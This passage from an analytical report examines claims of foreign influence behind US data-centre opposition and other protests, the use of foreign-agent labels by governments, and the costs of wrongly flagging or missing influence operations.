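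Gallup found 71 per cent opposed, while the University of Pennsylvania found 49 per cent at about the same time. The wording of the question or the choice of respondents must therefore matter, and no single figure is reliable enough to support an argument. But both pollsters that measured opposition twice found that it had risen by more than ten points. Gallup also found less opposition to living near a nuclear plant, at 53 per cent.

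Polls cannot show why people changed their minds, and Masley reports that a growing number of people think the change was too fast to be entirely domestic. Rough arithmetic makes the foreign explanation hard to believe. In Heatmap's polls, opposition rose by at least 21 percentage points in nine months. The United States has more than 150 million registered voters, so that is over 30 million people. If the 200 accounts on X had caused even a tenth of the change, each would have had to change the minds of more than 15,000 voters, and the operators OpenAI caught had trouble getting anyone to respond.

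The opposition has simpler explanations. Data centres are enormous, the largest proposals would use as much power as a city, and the companies behind them belong to some of the richest people in the country. Masley thinks this combination would have angered students just as easily in 2011, and attributes the backlash to American news coverage, social media and the ordinary politics of land use. Officials in both parties have also backed moratoriums. Jim Prosser, who once ran corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that something is "probably not a Chinese psyop" if Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agree on it.

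Foreign operators could still have had an effect that these polls would miss, since an operation can change what people talk about without changing what they believe. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University measured how much people talked about eleven stories that Storm-1516 had invented about luxury purchases by Volodymyr Zelensky and his wife. They searched X for words such as "Cartier", which hardly anybody had previously used in connection with Zelensky. On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of all posts about him in the week after it appeared, Linvill says in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

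That is a substantial effect, and a good reason not to assume that every foreign operation goes unnoticed. But the method only works for a story with its own vocabulary. A Chinese operator who complains about electricity bills uses the same words as everyone else and links to the same articles, so nobody could isolate the operator's share of the conversation by counting keywords. It therefore remains possible that foreign operators slightly increased how much Americans talked about data centres.

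### Who gains from the foreign explanation

Many of the people promoting the theory have money in artificial intelligence, as Brumfiel points out. O'Leary's company leads the project that the Utah protesters wanted to stop. Musk, who owns X, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. OpenAI needs them too. In the same June report, it exposed a second Chinese campaign, which was connected to fake accounts spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes industry groups accusing China-linked actors while local resistance threatened their members' building plans.

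A congressional committee cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, and several Wall Street banks have named political opposition as a risk to the whole AI sector. A company that can persuade a county commission that its critics are repeating Chinese propaganda may not have to answer their objections about water or electricity. Prosser regards the foreign explanation as messaging that large technology companies hope will change the conversation.

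Alethea has its own commercial interest. Its analysis ends by offering companies monitoring, help with takedowns and communications advice, all of which are easier to sell to a client who fears a foreign campaign.

A source's financial interest in a claim is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't justify rejecting the evidence the source provides. OpenAI would have benefited from reporting that Chinese propaganda had turned Americans against data centres, but it reported that the propaganda had failed. Alethea's customers might have liked to hear that their opponents were fake, but Alethea told them that the opposition was real. Because both companies reported findings that went against their interests, the rest of their findings are more credible. O'Leary had a similar financial interest but had no evidence for his claim.

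The critics have leanings too, but Masley finds the case against China weak despite favouring markets and economic growth. Masley probably goes too far in suggesting that the operators' behaviour makes direction by the Chinese Communist Party unlikely. OpenAI saw the operators' prompts and work reports, so its conclusion that they worked for provincial governments deserves more weight than an outsider's impression.

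The companies also have a reasonable case for publishing what they find. OpenAI argues that disclosure helps other companies, governments and the public recognise attempts to manipulate a legitimate debate. Operators test messages before they have an audience, so a report on a failed campaign may help somebody stop a more successful one. Readers of a post that appears to come from a worried American mother also have an interest in knowing that a contractor in China wrote it, even if everything it says about electricity prices is true.

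The argument justifies exposing the accounts, but it doesn't extend to the people who agree with them. Alethea makes the same distinction in its advice to corporate clients. It tells them to find out whether a post comes from a constituent, a foreign account or a domestic candidate before they respond, because a high share of bot activity "doesn't cancel out real grassroots concern". It warns that a company that gets this wrong may alienate the community.

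### Requests for official investigations

In early June 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and two of President Trump's advisers for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence in the dispute. One of the advisers was David Sacks, a technology investor and a regular host of *All-In*, the podcast where Baker had voiced his suspicion.

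Senator Tom Cotton also urged the Justice Department to investigate an alleged Chinese influence campaign funded by Singham, according to Nomani (2026), in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*. Other Republican lawmakers made a similar request to the acting attorney general in July, as Mizell (2026) reports in *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers*. In September, the chairmen of two House committees, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, appealed to the tax authorities, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*.

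Moolenaar had been more measured when OpenAI's findings came out. He accused Beijing of exploiting America's openness, but also said, "There are legitimate questions about data centers and Americans deserve answers" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). By September he was asking the government to examine American organisations, although OpenAI had found a team of people in China.

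Federal prosecutors in Manhattan are investigating Singham. *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) and Fox News both reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that a grand jury was investigating him. Fox said the investigation concerned alleged financial crimes. An investigation does not establish guilt, and even a conviction for such crimes would not show that China had organised the opposition to data centres.

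In mid-September, Trump blamed China for opposition to AI in a series of social media posts. That same week, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, may have to notify the government. In *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, Klippenstein (2026) interprets the warning as aimed at opponents of data centres. The timing makes this plausible, but the department named no particular protest, so the connection is Klippenstein's inference.

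On 3 December, Representative Pat Fallon of Texas called on the Justice Department to investigate Chinese links to the campaign against a $5 billion data centre in Maryland, according to *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026). No agency is known to have published evidence by then that a foreign government had directed or paid for the local opposition. Investigators could subpoena bank records to find out whether foreign money reached the Maryland campaign, but they would have to ask residents why they object to the data centre.

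## How do governments use the foreign-influence label against critics?

A government that blames foreigners for a protest can cite social media data as proof, as Chile's did in 2019. It can also order platforms to remove accounts, as India's did in 2021, or label groups as foreign agents by law, as Russia and Georgia do. In Chile, software produced the evidence, so outsiders could at least dispute the method. In most of the other cases, officials named no method, so nobody can measure how often they were wrong.

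### Chile's "big data" report

Protests over a 30-peso (about four US cents) rise in Santiago's metro fare turned into riots on 18 October 2019. Rioters burned at least 11 metro stations, so the government had good reason to ask whether somebody had organised the attacks. President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency that lasted until 27 October. On 25 October, about two million people marched across the country.

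In December the government gave prosecutors a report on the social media accounts that had discussed the unrest. According to MercoPress' *Piñera triggers more riots as he claims many videos on the protests* (2019), officials confirmed that it covered five million accounts, traced one in five tweets to other countries, and listed fans of K-pop, Korean pop music, among the most active users. The newspaper La Tercera published the 112-page report's contents. Dazed's *The influence of K-Pop is being linked to the Chilean riots* states that the report listed K-pop as a foreign influence alongside Russian news networks and celebrity activists. In a television interview that month, Piñera spoke of "participation by foreign governments and institutions" and claimed that many videos of police abuse were misleading or filmed abroad.

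Prosecutors had received the report, but the government would not release it to the public or name its source. In reply to a request under Chile's transparency law, the Subsecretaría del Interior (2020), part of the interior ministry, said the government had not commissioned or paid for the report. A third party had given it to the national intelligence agency, and everything the agency holds is secret.

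A similar analysis is public. *Protests in South America*, by Constella Intelligence, a data firm that grew out of Alto Analytics, covers the protests in Chile and Colombia. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought Alto's published study appeared to summarise the government's report. The two cannot be identical, because the study's data run to 25 December, after prosecutors had received the report, but their main figures are close.

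Constella found that 19 per cent of the posts it could locate came from outside Chile, including 3.1 per cent from Argentina and 2.7 per cent from Venezuela. About a million Chileans live abroad, more of them in Argentina than anywhere else, and they had obvious reasons to post about soldiers on the streets at home. An analyst can't call 19 per cent suspicious without knowing the usual foreign share of posts about a country in the news. In Constella's own data, foreign posts also made up 19 per cent of the discussion of Colombia's protests, and the largest foreign share, 4.9 per cent, came from Chile. If the foreign posts about Chile were evidence of interference, these figures would also be evidence that Chileans interfered in Colombia.

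People outside Chile organised a third of the 135 Facebook events that Constella found. Several of these were demonstrations in London, which people there would naturally organise.

The step most like a classifier was a test of how much each account posted. In the first two weeks, 9,827 accounts, or 0.5 per cent of the total, produced 28 per cent of the posts. Constella called their activity abnormal, but they averaged 815 posts each, or 58 a day, well below the 100 or so a day from @Ian56789, an account that turned out to belong to a real British man. A smaller group of 217 accounts averaged 235 posts a day, and automation is more plausible there. Still, high volume doesn't show that an account is fake, because a furious student under curfew is also likely to post often.

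The figure that most suggests a foreign state was involved concerns Venezuela, whose government was hostile to Piñera's. Constella found 175 very active accounts that posted about the protests in both Chile and Colombia. Of those that publicly shared a location, a number Constella does not give, 58 per cent were in Venezuela. Choosing accounts that posted about both protests would pick out operators working for Caracas, but also Venezuelans whose relatives were among the many who had emigrated to those countries. Constella's closing summary applies the 58 per cent to the very active accounts in general, of which there were more than 18,000 in the two countries.

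Baeza-Yates shows in *¿Representan los datos de medios sociales a Chile?* how a ranking can exaggerate foreign influence even when every number is correct. He imagines 250 accounts ranked by number of followers, 5 per cent of them foreign. The foreign accounts hold 20.8 per cent of the followers among the top 20 accounts, but only 11.3 per cent among all 250. An analyst who stopped at 20 because it is a round number would nearly double the apparent foreign share. Counting followers as people influenced is also a mistake, since many people follow accounts they disagree with.

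He also points out that Twitter had about 1.5 million active users in Chile, 8 per cent of the population, and that by one estimate only 29 per cent of those users were women. K-pop is popular with young people, and young people were protesting, so its fans would turn up in the data even if Korea had nothing to do with the unrest. These fans also post a great deal and organise hashtag campaigns for their favourite bands, so they would rank higher in any measure of activity.

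The best evidence of foreign influence was the public activity of the Russian broadcaster RT. It ranked ninth among the most influential profiles in Chile, and a sarcastic video by one of its presenters about the "real" causes of the unrest drew 5.7 million views. The US State Department had also seen signs of Russian trolling, so outsiders probably tried to exploit the protests. But the top-ranked profile was an anonymous blog that published street footage of police violence, and Constella itself concluded that influence campaigns had not created the unrest.

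Other Chilean institutions soon contradicted Piñera about the videos. The attorney general, Jorge Abbott, said that none of the images his office had analysed so far came from abroad. Sergio Micco, the head of the state human rights institute, had seen some misleading material but judged the "immense majority" authentic. Piñera then wrote that he had not expressed himself clearly enough.

Some people who posted such material had already had trouble keeping it online. *Libertad de expresión en el contexto de las protestas y movilizaciones sociales* (2020), by Fundación Datos Protegidos and the Observatorio del Derecho a la Comunicación, documents 283 cases between 18 October and 22 November of users who could not publish posts or who lost posts or whole accounts. These cases predate the "big data" report, so it cannot have caused them.

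### India's lists of accounts

India's government sent Twitter lists of accounts without publishing an analysis. Farmers, many of them Sikhs from Punjab, had camped outside Delhi for months to demand the repeal of three laws that opened agriculture to the market. On 26 January 2021, India's Republic Day, some of them clashed with police, and a crowd broke into the Red Fort, a national monument.

Officials had reason to worry about separatists. The campaign for Khalistan, an independent Sikh state, had led to an insurgency that killed thousands of people in the 1980s and 1990s. Sikhs for Justice, a separatist group that India has banned, offered money to anyone who would raise a Khalistan flag in Delhi on the day of the rally.

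On 31 January the IT ministry told Twitter to block 257 accounts and tweets. Twitter complied, then restored them within hours after a public outcry. The blocked accounts included those of the investigative magazine The Caravan and of activists who had shared news of the protest, as Elegant (2021) reports in *Twitter relents in its standoff with Indian government over farmer protest tweets*.

On 4 February the ministry sent a longer list of 1,178 accounts. According to NDTV, security agencies had flagged them as belonging to Khalistan sympathisers, or as backed by Pakistan and operating from foreign territory. This description mixes a political opinion, state backing and a location abroad. A Sikh bus driver in Birmingham who wants an independent Punjab, and whose cousin was camped outside Delhi, would have the opinion and the location but no state backing. Pakistan had a motive to inflame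 the protests and may well have run some of the accounts, but the ministry published nothing that would distinguish those accounts from one like the bus driver's.

An unnamed source also told NDTV that "many" of the accounts were automated bots. That is the only sign that software may have helped compile the list. The source did not say how many there were, how they were identified or what cutoff was used to classify an account as a bot. Even a proven bot could have had an Indian owner.

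Twitter (2021) reported receiving several orders under section 69A of India's Information Technology Act, which allows the government to block material for reasons such as national security and public order. After Twitter restored the accounts listed in a January order, the ministry served it with a notice of non-compliance. Its employees in India faced fines and up to seven years in prison.

By 10 February Twitter had acted against more than 500 of the listed accounts, permanently suspending some and hiding others from users in India. It left the hidden accounts visible abroad because it did not believe the orders were consistent with Indian law, according to NDTV Gadgets 360 (2021). It also refused to block journalists, news organisations, activists and politicians. That evening its executives met the ministry's top civil servant, who sternly warned them. Two days later official sources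 said Twitter had blocked more than 97 per cent of what the ministry had flagged, as reported in Telangana Today's *Twitter blocks 97 per cent of accounts, posts flagged by IT Ministry* (2021).

If that figure covers both lists, at most 43 of the 1,435 items stayed up. In that case, Twitter blocked some of the journalists, activists and politicians on the lists, unless all of them were among the items that stayed up. The sources argued that Twitter's compliance validated the orders. Compliance would be some evidence if Twitter had been free to refuse, but its staff faced possible prison terms, and a company under that threat will block an account whether or not Pakistan runs it.

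Outsiders had little chance of checking the official figure. The Wire (2021) searched a public database where Twitter sends removal orders and found just over 100 blocked tweets and accounts. Most of the tweets used a hashtag accusing Prime Minister Narendra Modi of planning a genocide of farmers. The accusation was inflammatory, and after the violence in Delhi the police feared it would cause more. This public-order argument would apply equally to a tweet from a farmer in Punjab.

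The government used section 69A again when farmers marched on Delhi in February 2024. Its orders of 19 February covered 177 accounts and links on Facebook, Instagram, X, Snapchat and Reddit. Newslaundry (2024) reports that the blocks were to last for the "duration of the agitation". Temporary blocks make sense if the aim was to quiet the protest. They make less sense as a response to a foreign operation, because its accounts would still be fake after the protest ended.

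### The case of Disha Ravi

One accusation from the farmers' protests came before a judge. In February 2021 the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg shared a "toolkit", an online document that suggested hashtags, times to post and other ways to support the farmers. Police arrested Disha Ravi, a 22-year-old climate activist from Bengaluru, for helping to edit it. They alleged that she had conspired with the Poetic Justice Foundation, a Canadian group they considered pro-Khalistan, and that the document was linked to the violence of 26 January.

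The toolkit was an attempt to coordinate posts, and some of the people behind it were abroad. Software of the kind described earlier could have correctly linked everybody who followed the toolkit's instructions. But the police needed to show more than coordination and foreign involvement, and Judge Dharmendra Rana granted Ravi bail on 23 February because they had not. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, he found no evidence connecting her to the violence, no call to violence in the toolkit, and only "scanty and sketchy evidence" overall.

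Rana wrote that contact with people of dubious reputation is not an offence, and that its purpose is what matters. He would not presume that Ravi supported separatism just because she had shared a platform with people who opposed the same laws. He also held that free speech includes "the right to seek a global audience". He agreed with police that conspiracies are hard to prove, but observed that it is virtually impossible for a defendant to prove that one did not exist.

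A bail ruling is a judgement on the evidence so far and does not acquit anyone. Ravi later asked the Delhi High Court to relax a condition on foreign travel. The police opposed her request in September 2023, more than two and a half years after her arrest, because their investigation was still incomplete, according to LatestLY.

### Laws that create foreign agents

A foreign-agent law lets a government apply the label without examining any posts. Russia's 2012 law covered organisations that took foreign money and engaged in "political activity", a phrase broad enough to include election monitoring. Golos, a group that recorded fraud at polling stations, was an early target. A Moscow court fined it in 2013 over prize money from a Norwegian human rights organisation, although Golos said it had turned the money down.

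Since December 2022, Russian officials have been able to apply the label without evidence of foreign funding. The law covers people and groups "under foreign influence", and its definition of influence includes persuasion. If a historian in Kazan attends a seminar in Berlin, changes her mind about the war and writes about it, the justice ministry can argue that she qualifies. The ministry can add her to its register without a court's approval. The register had passed 1,000 names by 2025. People on it must attach the label to whatever they publish, and cannot teach children or run for office. In October 2025, Russia reduced the number of earlier penalties for breaking these rules needed to bring a criminal case from two to one.

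Russian officials defend their country's foreign-agent law by pointing to the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The comparison is partly fair, since the American act also uses the word "agent" and has broad language. But it requires a person to act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, so persuasion alone does not make someone an agent.

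Georgia's 2024 law required any non-profit group or media company that received more than 20 per cent of its income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". A women's shelter with a quarter of its budget from a Danish foundation would have to register, but a commentator who took instructions from an embassy without being paid would not. The governing party, Georgian Dream, argued that foreign donors financed much of the country's civil society and that citizens should know who they were. That is a fair case for publishing accounts. However, the share of a group's income that comes from abroad does not establish that it serves a foreign power, and a group could publish its accounts without declaring that it does.

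Parliament passed a tougher law in April 2025, which the government presented as a copy of the American act. It took effect on 31 May, extends to individuals and allows prison sentences of up to five years. Parliament also began requiring government consent for foreign grants that April. In August prosecutors froze the bank accounts of seven organisations in a sabotage investigation, alleging that the organisations had bought masks and other equipment for protesters. Such purchases could be evidence of support for a protest, but not that a foreign state ordered the purchases.

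Hungary created the Sovereignty Protection Office to apply the label. The office began work in February 2024 with the power to investigate organisations and publish its conclusions, but not to fine anyone. The organisations could not appeal against what it published. Its first subjects included Transparency International's Hungarian branch, which studies corruption, and the investigative news site Átlátszó. Viktor Orbán's government had a real grievance, because an American group had given millions of dollars to the opposition's 2022 campaign. But neither Transparency International nor Átlátszó was a party seeking office, and a grant for studying corruption in public contracts is poor evidence that the findings are wrong or that a foreigner dictated them.

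In Hungary, a May 2025 bill would have let the government list foreign-funded organisations and cut off their income from abroad, but the governing party postponed the vote. Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office.

None of these laws depends on a classifier. They let officials apply the label without showing who directs a speaker, based either on something easier to prove, such as where a grant came from, or on a criterion so vague that officials can always show it is met.

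### Canada's convoy and the intelligence service

In Canada, other institutions could examine ministers' claims. In late January 2022, truckers and their supporters began occupying central Ottawa to protest against Covid-19 rules. Others blocked border crossings with the United States. Early on, a host on the public broadcaster CBC asked a minister whether Russian actors might have instigated the protest, and CBC later issued a clarification. On 14 February, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act for the first time since parliament passed it in 1988. Bill Blair, the minister for emergency preparedness, described the border blockades as largely foreign-funded.

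Some of the convoy's money came from abroad. After the fundraising site GoFundMe closed the convoy's main campaign, organisers moved to an American site, GiveSendGo. Hackers published a list of GiveSendGo donors, which showed that more than half of the donations came from the United States, although Canadians had given more money in total. GoFundMe's president told a parliamentary committee that 88 per cent of the money raised on its site had come from Canada. An official from Canada's financial intelligence agency described the donors as people who were fed up with the pandemic rules and gave their own money.

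Ministers could therefore truthfully say that many foreigners had donated to support the convoy. But the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which had looked into whether a foreign state was behind it, saw no indication that any state had funded the protests, spread disinformation to support them or tried to send people to join them. Foreign trolls may still have posted about the convoy. RT covered it eagerly, and spammers in other countries ran Facebook groups for similar American convoys. However, the service could draw on intelligence that outsiders lack, and its finding did not help the government discredit the protesters.

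The public learned of the assessment because the Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every use. The commission under Justice Paul Rouleau questioned ministers, police and intelligence officials in public and published many of their documents. In February 2023 Rouleau reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency, although a federal court later disagreed. The government relied on the risk of serious violence, not on covert foreign influence, which Canadian law also treats as a security threat.

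The convoy's supporters in Canada had blocked trade and kept residents awake with their horns for weeks. The government could respond to them on those grounds without showing that they were foreign agents, and it eventually did.

### Serbia and Iran

Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, has repeatedly called the student-led protests in his country a foreign-backed "colour revolution", the term for the uprisings that toppled several post-communist governments. They began after the canopy of a renovated railway station in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people. In February 2025 police searched the offices of four civil society groups that had received American aid. Prosecutors cited statements by American officials, who were then dismantling the US aid agency and accusing it of misusing money. Those statements added no evidence about the Serbian groups, much as the FBI had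 added none when it passed on Ukraine's lists of accounts.

Iran's rulers went much further in the crackdown of January 2026. The protests had started on 28 December among Tehran shopkeepers angry about the currency's collapse. On 9 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, described protesters as vandals trying to please the American president. A week later he acknowledged that several thousand people had died, and blamed people linked to Israel and the United States. State television broadcast confessions by detainees. Human rights groups have long condemned this practice because interrogators often use force to get the confessions. A law approved in October 2025 had already increased the penalties for spying and for cooperating with hostile states, and it even covered sending material to hostile media.

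Iran's enemies did take an interest in the protests. On 29 December a Persian-language account associated with Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, urged Iranians to take to the streets and said it was with them "in the field". In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already exposed a covert network of more than 50 fake X accounts that used AI-generated material to encourage an uprising. It judged that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one.

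These are better grounds for suspicion than Chile's government had, but they don't show that any particular protester was working for a foreign power. Shopkeepers who could no longer afford to restock had their own reason to protest, and the shops had closed a day before the Mossad message appeared. An intelligence service that wants to frighten a rival government also has good reason to exaggerate its presence. The fake accounts are evidence about whoever ran them, and Iranian officials published no analysis connecting those accounts to the people they arrested or shot. No classifier is known to have played a part.

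## What does a wrong flag cost, and what does a missed operation cost?

When a platform removes an activist's account by mistake, she cannot reach her supporters through it until the platform restores it. How much that matters depends on the timing. The organisers of the 2018 Washington protest lost their event page less than two weeks beforehand and had time to build another. If Facebook had deleted the page the day before the protest, an apology the following week would have done little to help them.

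Being labelled foreign can do more damage than losing an account, because other people begin to avoid anyone with the label. Nasiliu.net was Russia's leading support centre for victims of domestic violence until it closed in 2025. Its founder, Anna Rivina, describes in The Moscow Times (2025) how the "foreign agent" law stopped it first from holding events and then from doing educational work. Victims became afraid to approach it, and more and more services refused to help, although nobody had accused the victims of anything. The Kennan Institute points out that Russia can also classify people as "affiliated with foreign agents", which gives colleagues a reason to avoid them.

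The label also affects people who have not received it yet. The European Court of Human Rights held in October 2024 that Russia's rules had created "a climate of suspicion and distrust toward independent voices" (quoted in Radchenkova, 2025, *Foreign Agent Laws*). A study of Georgian media in 2024, an election year, linked that country's law to intimidation and self-censorship among journalists (reported in Mchedlidze, 2025, *Study Warns of Rising Repression and Media Censorship in Georgia*). Journalists also faced other political pressure that year, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

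All of this evidence comes from laws, and a platform's mistaken takedown will usually do less harm. But if a platform publicly attributes a dissident's account to a foreign power, her government can cite the finding when it arrests her, and the platform can't free her by restoring the account.

### How an accusation changes what people think of a protest

Two survey experiments measured how a claim of foreign backing affects public support for a movement. Political scientists asked 2,563 Americans in August 2020 and 2,664 Canadians in spring 2021 to read about an imaginary protest by 5,000 people against an oil pipeline. About a third of the participants read that no foreign country had interfered. The others read that intelligence agencies were either 75 or 100 per cent certain that Russia, Norway or Saudi Arabia had given the protesters money or training.

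Reading about foreign help raised the share of respondents who strongly agreed that the government should arrest the protesters, by 6.8 percentage points in the United States and 8.4 in Canada. It lowered the share who strongly agreed that the government should give in to the protesters' demands, by 5.1 points in the United States and 3.7 in Canada. Respondents doubted the protesters' commitment to their cause but did not change their own views on environmental policy.

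The timing of the foreign help made no measurable difference. In some versions the help began six months before the protest, and in others several weeks after it started. Respondents punished a movement that a foreign power had only joined about as much as one it might have helped create. Support for repression also rose more among people who cared strongly about the environment, whose sympathy the protesters might have expected, than among those who cared little.

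The real effect of an accusation could be smaller. The comparison group read an explicit statement that nobody had interfered, which probably widened the gap. The intelligence finding was also true within the story, and a president who offers no evidence may convince fewer people. Open support from abroad may also have a different effect from covert help. Asadzadehmamaghani, whose dissertation includes a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans about Black Lives Matter, found that the identity of the foreign supporter mattered.

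Labels on individual posts can also reduce belief. *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* describes an experiment in which 1,483 Americans saw a false post about the 2020 election, and some also saw a prominent warning that it came from a "Russian government" or "foreign government" account. The researchers tested both warnings on Democrats and Republicans who used Facebook or Twitter, which made eight combinations. In five, the warning lowered the probability that someone called the post truthful by 8.3 to 26.4 per cent. Neither warning had a significant effect on Republicans who used Facebook.

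The experiment did not test false warnings on genuine posts. But readers reacted to the warning even though they could not check it, so a false warning would probably also make them less likely to believe an honest citizen's post. A later experiment found no effect from the tags Twitter attached to state media, seemingly because people rarely noticed them (*State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*). A wrong label may therefore do little harm in small grey type but could do a good deal in a headline or a minister's speech.

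People are also ready to believe accusations of this kind. In four nationally representative American studies with 1,986 participants, people were more likely to attribute a tweet to a bot if they disagreed with it, whether it came from a real Russian bot or a human. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports a similar bias among 452 Twitter users, who tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. The bias may differ between political sides. *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 656 participants in which Republicans were worse at telling bots from people, and conservative profiles were more confusing.

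This may help explain why weak evidence about the AfD spread so widely after the Yandex strikes. Lead Stories' *FAKE Chart Shows Future AfD Bot Activity Drop* (2026) found that one popular chart of the party's supposed bots was a prediction based on made-up data.

Repeated accusations may divide opinion about the accused. CRRC Georgia, a research organisation, found in its 2024 survey that distrust of non-governmental organisations had grown among supporters of the ruling party and people who trusted pro-government media, while trust had grown among those who trusted opposition outlets.

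### When people stop believing true findings

Wrong flags can also discredit the people who find real operations. The US State Department office that presented the doubtful list of "Chinese" accounts in 2020 no longer exists, and its critics still accuse it of censorship. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that received 15 tips from that office during the 2020 election. Thirteen mentioned foreign state media, and the researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform. None included a request to remove anything.

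DiResta blames politicians for misrepresenting this work. She has an interest in defending it, but she linked to the full documents, which Congressman Jim Jordan had released three years earlier. Her account suggests that a field can lose public trust even when its critics exaggerate its mistakes. Real mistakes, such as the list of accounts that followed Chinese diplomats, make the exaggerations easier to believe. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, including one of a campaign run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Outsiders can now seldom do the same checks when a platform announces a takedown, so it is harder to tell whether an accusation is true.

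### What Storm-1516 achieved

The best measurement of what an operation can do when nobody stops it comes from Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*. This is the Clemson study, mentioned earlier, of the 11 stories about luxury purchases that Storm-1516 invented for Volodymyr Zelensky and his wife, which appeared between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers took the share of posts about the couple that contained each story's keywords, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after, and estimated

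$$y_{it} = a_i + \sum_{j=0}^{4} B_j W_{j,it} + e_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the share for story $i$ in week $t$, and $a_i$ is that story's usual level before its release. $W_{j,it}$ equals 1 in the week that falls $j$ weeks after release and 0 otherwise, so $B_j$ is the average rise in that week. $e_{it}$ is the error term. They ran the same analysis on Google searches and on posts that implied Zelensky was corrupt.

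| Share of posts or searches about the couple | Usual level | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the story's keywords | 0.0% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points | No clear rise |
| Posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No clear rise | No clear rise |
| Google searches with the keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |

The first figure is the "about 8 per cent" that Linvill gave in his interview. X carried roughly 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 8 per cent of the posts in an average week would be about 40,000. The second row matters more because the total for corruption accusations rose from about 10 per cent to 17, so the invented stories did not simply replace other accusations. The searches suggest that real people were paying attention.

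Each burst was short, and over the 78 weeks of the study the 11 bursts together raised the share of posts implying corruption by about a tenth. The method assumes that no other news pushed the figures up in the same weeks, and 11 stories are a small sample. A language model sorted the posts for the second row. It found only 58 per cent of the corruption posts that human coders had identified, although 87 per cent of those it marked were correct.

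Some of the people who repeated the stories had power over American aid to Ukraine. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the one about yachts while arguing against more funding, and JD Vance also repeated one of the operation's invented stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Both politicians already opposed the aid, so this does not prove that the stories changed a vote. But politicians who see a subject everywhere may conclude that their supporters care about it, and Warren and colleagues think this could change policy without changing anybody's beliefs.

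Rapid fact-checking did not stop the campaign. Fact-checkers checked nearly every story, but posts debunking the corruption claims made up less than 0.4 per cent of the conversation. EDMO's *From Zelensky to Magyar* (2026) lists newer false stories, including ones about a ranch in Wyoming and a stolen Cézanne.

A more aggressive classifier might not have stopped it either. Viginum, the French government's agency for foreign digital interference, examined 77 of the operation's stories and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading. It found no widespread use of coordinated fake accounts. Meduza reports that one account, Johnny Midnight, published almost 60 of the stories to more than 630,000 followers. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment. Lowering the threshold for detecting coordinated fake accounts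 would have flagged more genuine campaigners and still missed most of these influencers.

### The midterm networks of 2022

The six networks that Twitter exposed before the 2022 American midterms put in a lot of effort for little engagement, and most of their tweets received no likes. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* that Americans still dominated the conversations the networks had tried to enter.

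One network was moderately successful despite the low average. Its 16 accounts produced only 3.5 per cent of the tweets but collected 1.36 million likes by posing as liberal Americans and joining groups whose members agreed to follow each other. Nearly 30,000 people liked its most popular tweet, about Zelensky turning down an offer of asylum, but it is hard to see what Iran gained from that.

Likes are an imperfect measure of reach, since people can read a tweet without liking it. The total also seems to include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author, so some of the tweets without likes may have been more visible than they look. Likes are also cheap to buy. *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media* (2023) reports that researchers paid $3.85 for 100 likes, enough to put a tweet at the top of the main Twitter feed on Danish politics.

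The networks also got closer to real activists than the likes suggest. One Iran-linked account posed as a progressive group called 10Votes, whose logo appeared on the partner page of a genuine voting-rights campaign. A candidate for county office in Texas shared the group's endorsement. In Florida, a China-linked account asked two local groups how to join their abortion-rights rally, then backed out, citing a business trip. These contacts changed little at the time, but an opponent could later use them to call the campaigns foreign fronts. The pipeline experiments suggest that the public might not care that the fake partner joined after the campaign had begun. A missed operation can therefore lead to a genuine campaign being wrongly flagged later.

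Automated accounts may also weaken a movement from inside. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, followed 92,078 Twitter users at the core of the George Floyd protests from June to September 2020. Groups that had more contact with bots in June had lost more of the ties among their human members by September, and the loss was concentrated among supporters of Black Lives Matter.

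But their classifier marked 55 per cent of these users as bots. Raising its cutoff from 0.65 to 0.75 reduced the share to 42 per cent, reclassifying some 12,000 accounts as human. Bot detectors have often mistaken very active people for bots. If that happened here, the result may partly reflect how groups around very active organisers thin out after a protest ends.

### Effort, reach and changed opinion

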